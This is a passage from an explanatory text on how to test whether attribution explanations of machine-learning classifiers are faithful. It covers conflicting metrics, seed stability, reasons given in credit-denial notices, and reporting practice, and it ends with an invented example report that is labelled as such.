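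Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness, because the tests only compare a model's outputs with one another. A model's answer and explanation could agree even if separate internal processes produced them. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave different results for the same models and data.

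This objection is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof, but failures are still informative. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves describe self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Suppose Model A could write and gave the word "film" as its reason for calling "not good film" negative. Deleting "film" leaves the probability at 0.9, which refutes the explanation without any access to the weights. If the explanation named "not" instead, it would pass, because deleting "not" lowers the probability to 0.1, but this wouldn't prove that the explanation is faithful.

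A failed insertion test is weaker evidence than this, because no prediction about the inserted word follows from the explanation. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion might shift the model's focus to other words, which then determine the answer. An evaluator could check for this by deleting the words that the explanation does mention and seeing whether the model still makes the new prediction.

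## When the tests disagree: choosing a test and reporting the result

These tests often give conflicting results on the same explanations. For "not good film", one ranking of the words scored better on comprehensiveness and another scored better on sufficiency. Similar conflicts appear in large experiments, for more than one reason.

### An edge detector in first place

The evidence goes back to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), which studied a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The paper compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which never runs the network. Two of its tests deleted pixels step by step and averaged the fall in the network's score. A large fall is good when the test starts with the pixels the method scored highest, and a small fall is good when it starts with the lowest.

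In the deletion tests that replaced pixels with the average colour, gradient times input ranked best when the highest-scoring pixels were replaced first. When the lowest-scoring pixels were replaced first, it ranked worst and the edge detector ranked best.

Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes. First, the edge detector gives low scores to areas of even colour, and painting these over removes little information. Second, gradient times input gives some pixels negative scores, so the second test began by deleting pixels that counted against the class rather than irrelevant ones. The network was already more than 99% confident about 59% of the photographs, so deleting those pixels could raise its confidence very little. On the 1,600 photographs where its confidence was 80% or less, the methods with negative scores did beat random deletion.

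They also checked whether each test ranked the methods consistently from one photograph to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means the same ranking for every photograph, and 0 means the rankings look random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. An average over 10,000 photographs is therefore a poor guide to which method is best for the next one. The test may still be sound, since a method may describe the network well on some photographs and badly on others.

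A third test correlated each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Its results correlated at only 0.00 to 0.34 with those of the highest-first deletion test, depending on the attribution method. Even two versions of that deletion test that differed only in replacement colour gave results that correlated at just 0.57 to 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and say their results illustrate what can happen rather than how tests behave in general.

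### When tests agree

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *DocXEval*. They applied 13 attribution methods to four models that read documents such as forms and receipts, and compared nine measures of faithfulness across eight datasets.

| Measure | What it checks | Correlation with the other measures |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, area between deletion curves, sufficiency, faithfulness estimation, faithfulness correlation | Whether high-scoring features have large effects | Strong among these five |
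| Sensitivity-N | Whether the scores of a random group add up to the group's effect | About 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Whether larger scores go with larger effects, ignoring signs | Weak |
| Infidelity, with random noise | Whether the scores predict the effect of a noisy change | None |
| Monotonicity | Whether the output rises at every step as features return, least important first | None |

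Monotonicity failed because nearly every explanation scored 0. It gives a 1 only if the output never falls, so even one tiny dip produces a 0.

The result for infidelity is more surprising, because Sensitivity-N is a version of the same formula. But Sensitivity-N replaces random groups of features, while the noisy version of infidelity compares the whole document with a noisy copy of the empty reference. The noisy version therefore mostly checks a single overall total, and most attribution methods scored nearly the same on it. This is a reason to avoid the noisy version, but not the formula itself.

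The strong correlations are not five independent confirmations. The measures that delete features all used the same replacements, and so did the attribution methods that needed a reference. If a replacement produced strange input, it could distort several results in the same way. The area between deletion curves is also computed from the same model runs as AOPC. Occlusion, which ranked first for faithfulness, computes its scores by removing parts of the input, much as the tests do.

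Saifullah and colleagues also found that many differences between methods were not statistically significant. The three methods that did best overall could still produce very different explanations of the same model. On one collection of scanned documents, attention weights suggested that the model relied mainly on the page image, which supplied up to 80% of the most important features. Integrated gradients suggested that it relied mainly on the text. A developer could investigate this directly by replacing the image, then the text, and measuring how much accuracy falls each time.

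### Agreement between methods is not a test

One could try to settle such a conflict by trusting the methods that agree with each other. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) examined this idea with five attribution methods and attention, using five datasets and two models, a recurrent network and DistilBERT. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation on the SST2 film reviews.

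| Pair of methods | Recurrent network | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The highest correlation in each column is between Gradient SHAP and integrated gradients, because they use the same calculation. Gradient SHAP and Deep SHAP barely agree on DistilBERT, even though both approximate Shapley values.

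Agreement can be worthless as evidence that explanations are faithful, since two copies of the word-list program agree on every review. Some disagreements are harmless, such as the one between leave-one-out and Shapley values in the toy review. Rank correlation also counts the order of words that hardly matter, so it can understate agreement. In one SST2 sentence, almost every method highlighted "technically", but the average correlation between the methods was 0.01.

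Neely and colleagues recommend having people check whether explanations fit human intuition, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from those other tests, because the word list would fit human intuition too.

### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues help explain why tests conflict by describing a test of a fixed model in terms of three choices: which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original x, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

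faithfulness = combine over all x′ [ assessment of s(x) and s(x′) ]

| Test | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | The score falls | One result, or an average over several sizes |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | One result, or an average over several sizes |
| Infidelity | Random changes from a stated distribution | The score changes by the predicted amount | Mean squared error |
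| Faithfulness correlation | The text with random groups of features replaced | Groups with higher total scores have larger effects | Correlation |

The last two tests can disagree even when they use the same altered inputs, because only infidelity depends on the overall scale of the scores.

Shanklin and colleagues call two tests rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the tests rank two explanations in opposite orders. They use the four-feature model mentioned earlier to prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are all rank-non-equivalent to one another. The model's score is 20 when all four features are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The rationale in each case is the two highest-scoring features.

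| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each test. Better measurement wouldn't resolve the conflict, because there is no sampling error here and no doubt about how the model responds to unusual inputs. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until the explanation's purpose and use are specified.

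Two tests are non-equivalent if they conflict in even one case, so the definition doesn't show how often tests conflict in practice. In *DocXEval*, AOPC and sufficiency correlated strongly across real models and documents, even though a conflict between them is always possible.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their description to lending, where the law partly defines the claim. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders who refuse someone credit to state the "principal reasons", which must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying this requirement to complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of the rule in 2026, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

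Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their log-odds of default, ln(p/(1 − p)), among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

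A denial notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should help people see where they fell short. This is a good reason to choose a reference close to the approval threshold. Suppose an applicant has a six-year credit history, a barely approved applicant typically has five years, and a very strong one has fifteen. Compared with the strong applicant, the six-year history looks like a reason for refusal, although it would have been long enough for approval. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

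The rules don't require a reference near the threshold. Under the official interpretation, a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score is acceptable, but so is a comparison with the average of all applicants. The main argument for a reference near the threshold is therefore the purpose of the notice.

How to treat joint effects is still an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

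| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payment | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name the missed payment and the inquiries. If the applicant is 3.5 above the cut-off for refusal, correcting only one of those would not change the decision, but correcting only the credit-use figure would. If that figure was recorded wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

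Ranking factors by their individual effects doesn't always work either. If the model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, improving only one changes nothing, so both factors get a score of 0. Shapley values would divide the penalty between them.

Shanklin and colleagues leave this question unresolved. They also examine only the choice of comparisons in detail and leave how to assess and combine the results to future work. An auditor can still test factors in pairs as well as one at a time, which would reveal both kinds of joint effect.

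### Unreliable tests or different claims?

Others draw a harsher conclusion from the conflicts. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, which found that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite researchers who doubt whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal for graph neural networks.

Both views are right about some conflicts. A heat-map user's claim doesn't depend on whether deleted pixels are replaced with grey or with random colours. When that choice changes which method ranks first, as it did for Tomsett and colleagues, the test is unreliable for the user's purpose. A monotonicity score that is nearly always 0 is also a poor measurement, whatever the claim. But the conflict in the four-feature model comes from three different claims about the same known behaviour, and discarding the tests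 would not remove it.

Two tests may disagree because a measurement is unreliable or because they measure different things. An evaluator can usually tell which by repeating each test on the same claim with a new random seed, more texts or another reasonable replacement. If a test's result changes, its measurement is unreliable. If both results stay the same and still conflict, the tests probably measure different things.

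The same setting can be part of the measurement in one case and part of the claim in another. The replacement colour in a photograph is usually a technical detail, but the reference applicant in a credit notice determines what the lender is explaining. Shanklin and colleagues also say that the choice of reference can belong to either the measurement or the claim.

### Different seeds and different methods

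Even a well-chosen test gives a result only for the particular trained models tested. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, measured how much explanations vary between equally accurate models. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model, RoBERTa for English and CamemBERT for French. The copies differed only in the random seed, which controlled the order of the training texts, the dropout and the initial weights of the final classification layer.

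They kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and used only texts that all of these models classified the same way. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the tokens. The method uses no random sampling, so any variation had to come from the models. They measured stability by correlating each model's scores with the average scores of the other models.

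In the simplest task, every text was a ten-word sentence that contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the class. Stability was almost perfect. In a second version, random words replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models could still learn the task perfectly, but stability in that class fell to about 0.7, on a scale where random scores would give about 0.

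A correlation of 0.7 with an average overstates how well two individual models agree. If every pair of models has the same correlation r, and their scores have a similar spread, the correlation of one model with the average of many others is

r / √r = √r

A stability of 0.7 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7² = 0.49 between two models. A developer who retrains a classifier with a new seed could see a noticeably different heat-map even though the accuracy is the same.

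This variation doesn't show that the explanations are unfaithful, because equally accurate models may rely on different words. Loncour and colleagues leave open how stability relates to faithfulness. Stability also differed between real tasks, and between classes within one task. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a result for one model applies to another, and should repeat the tests after retraining. If the claim is about a type of model rather than one released model, the report should give the spread of results across several seeds.

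Comparisons between models also depend on the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and measured how much the areas highlighted before fine-tuning overlapped with those highlighted afterwards. With the method LayerCAM, the overlap was 0.777 for InceptionV3 and 0.699 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, it was 0.643 for InceptionV3 and 0.690 for DenseNet201. Because the order of the two models reversed, a company could report whichever result favoured its product.

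Elangovan and Ting want anyone who makes a stability claim to name the attribution method or base the claim on several methods. Naming the method is a sensible minimum. But fine-tuning changes the network, and an accurate explanation may have to change with it, so high stability is not always a good sign.

### From a claim to a threshold

The evaluator should first write down what the explanation claims and who will rely on it, then choose a test that could show the claim to be false. This rules out testing leave-one-out with single-word deletions.

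The right test differs between a developer looking for shortcuts and an auditor checking the reasons in credit notices:

| Choice | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | If the model relies on a cue, the heat-map ranks its words among the top five | The stated reasons mattered most to this refusal |
| Comparisons | Texts with planted cues, on models trained with and without them | The applicant's file with factors set to the values of a barely approved applicant, singly and in pairs |
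| Favourable response | The cue's words reach the top five only when the model uses the cue | No unstated factor has a larger effect than a stated one |
| Combination | Share of cues found, for each type of cue | Number of notices that fail |
| More serious error | Missing a shortcut | Giving a false reason or leaving out a principal one |

The developer can tolerate some false alarms, because deleting or swapping the suspicious words will expose most of them. The auditor has to test the released model, so planted cues are ruled out. The auditor should also draw the notices at random rather than let the lender select them, and should count individual failures, because an average over many notices could hide the people who received wrong reasons. The auditor's favourable response also assumes that a principal reason is one with a large effect. The report should state this assumption because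 the law does not settle the question.

The evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing the results and set it relative to a random control. For each text, subtract the random control's result from the explanation's. With n texts, an approximate 95% interval for the average lead is

mean lead ± 1.96 · (standard deviation / √n)

If the standard deviation is 0.4, the margin is about 0.04 for 400 texts and 0.008 for 10,000. With 10,000 texts, a lead of 0.01 would be statistically significant but too small to be useful to most readers. It is better to choose the smallest lead that would matter, such as 0.10, and require the whole interval to lie above it.

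Results can differ widely between texts even when the interval for the average is narrow, as they did in Tomsett and colleagues' experiment. People usually read one heat-map at a time, so the report should also include how often the explanation did worse than the random control.

All the tests belong in the report, including those the explanation failed. If a worthless explanation had a 5% chance of passing each of five independent tests, its chance of passing at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. An evaluator who published only the tests it passed could present that explanation as faithful.

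Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist. It covers:

1. the model and the exact output explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any changes to the scores before display
3. the reference
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling method
6. the mathematical properties that the scores satisfy
7. the number of samples or steps, the seeds and the approximation error
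8. the results of a randomisation test
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known weaknesses that apply in this setting

Their two worked examples each fit into a paragraph, so following the list need not be a burden. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. An author could satisfy the ninth item with whichever measure gave the best result, and the list does not require a random control or a threshold set in advance. A report should therefore also state the claim, the intended use, the thresholds and every test that was run.

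### A sample report

All the details and numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When the classifier relies on a planted cue, all the cue's words rank among the five highest-scoring words |
| Use | Developers choose words to investigate; customers do not see the heat-maps |
| Model | BERT classifier for 20-word film reviews, 93% accuracy, five training seeds |
| Output | Logit of the predicted class; the deletion test uses its probability |
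| Method | Integrated gradients, 300 steps, mask-token reference; word scores are sums of token scores, ranked with their signs |
| Settings tried | Zeros, padding and mask tokens as references, on 200 separate reviews |
| Properties | The scores add up to the change in output, apart from approximation error |

The team fixed the thresholds before running the tests. Brackets contain 95% intervals, and all results come from the first seed unless stated otherwise.

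| Test | Threshold | Random control | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores, 500 reviews | Every gap below 1% | – | Largest gap 0.6% | Pass |
| Random weights, 10 sets | Average rank correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | Pass |
| Planted single word, 1,000 reviews | Found in at least 95% | 25% | 98.1% (97.3 to 98.9) | Pass |
| Planted ordered pair, 1,000 reviews | Both words found in at least 95% | 5% | 81.4% (79.0 to 83.8) | **Fail** |
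| Deletion of the top word, 400 reviews | Lead over random of at least 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.31; lead 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | Pass |

Across the five seeds, the method found both words of the pair in 74% to 86% of reviews. In the deletion test, it did worse than the random control on 124 of the 400 reviews (31%). On a model trained without the cues, the planted single word reached the top five in 27% of reviews, close to the 25% expected by chance. After small random changes to the embeddings, the new scores had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the original ones.

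Developers can use these heat-maps to look for single-word shortcuts in classifiers of this type. A heat-map that shows no suspicious pair is not evidence that the model ignores word pairs, so developers should search for word-pair shortcuts by swapping and deleting words. The team did not test longer reviews or cues that consist of a missing word.
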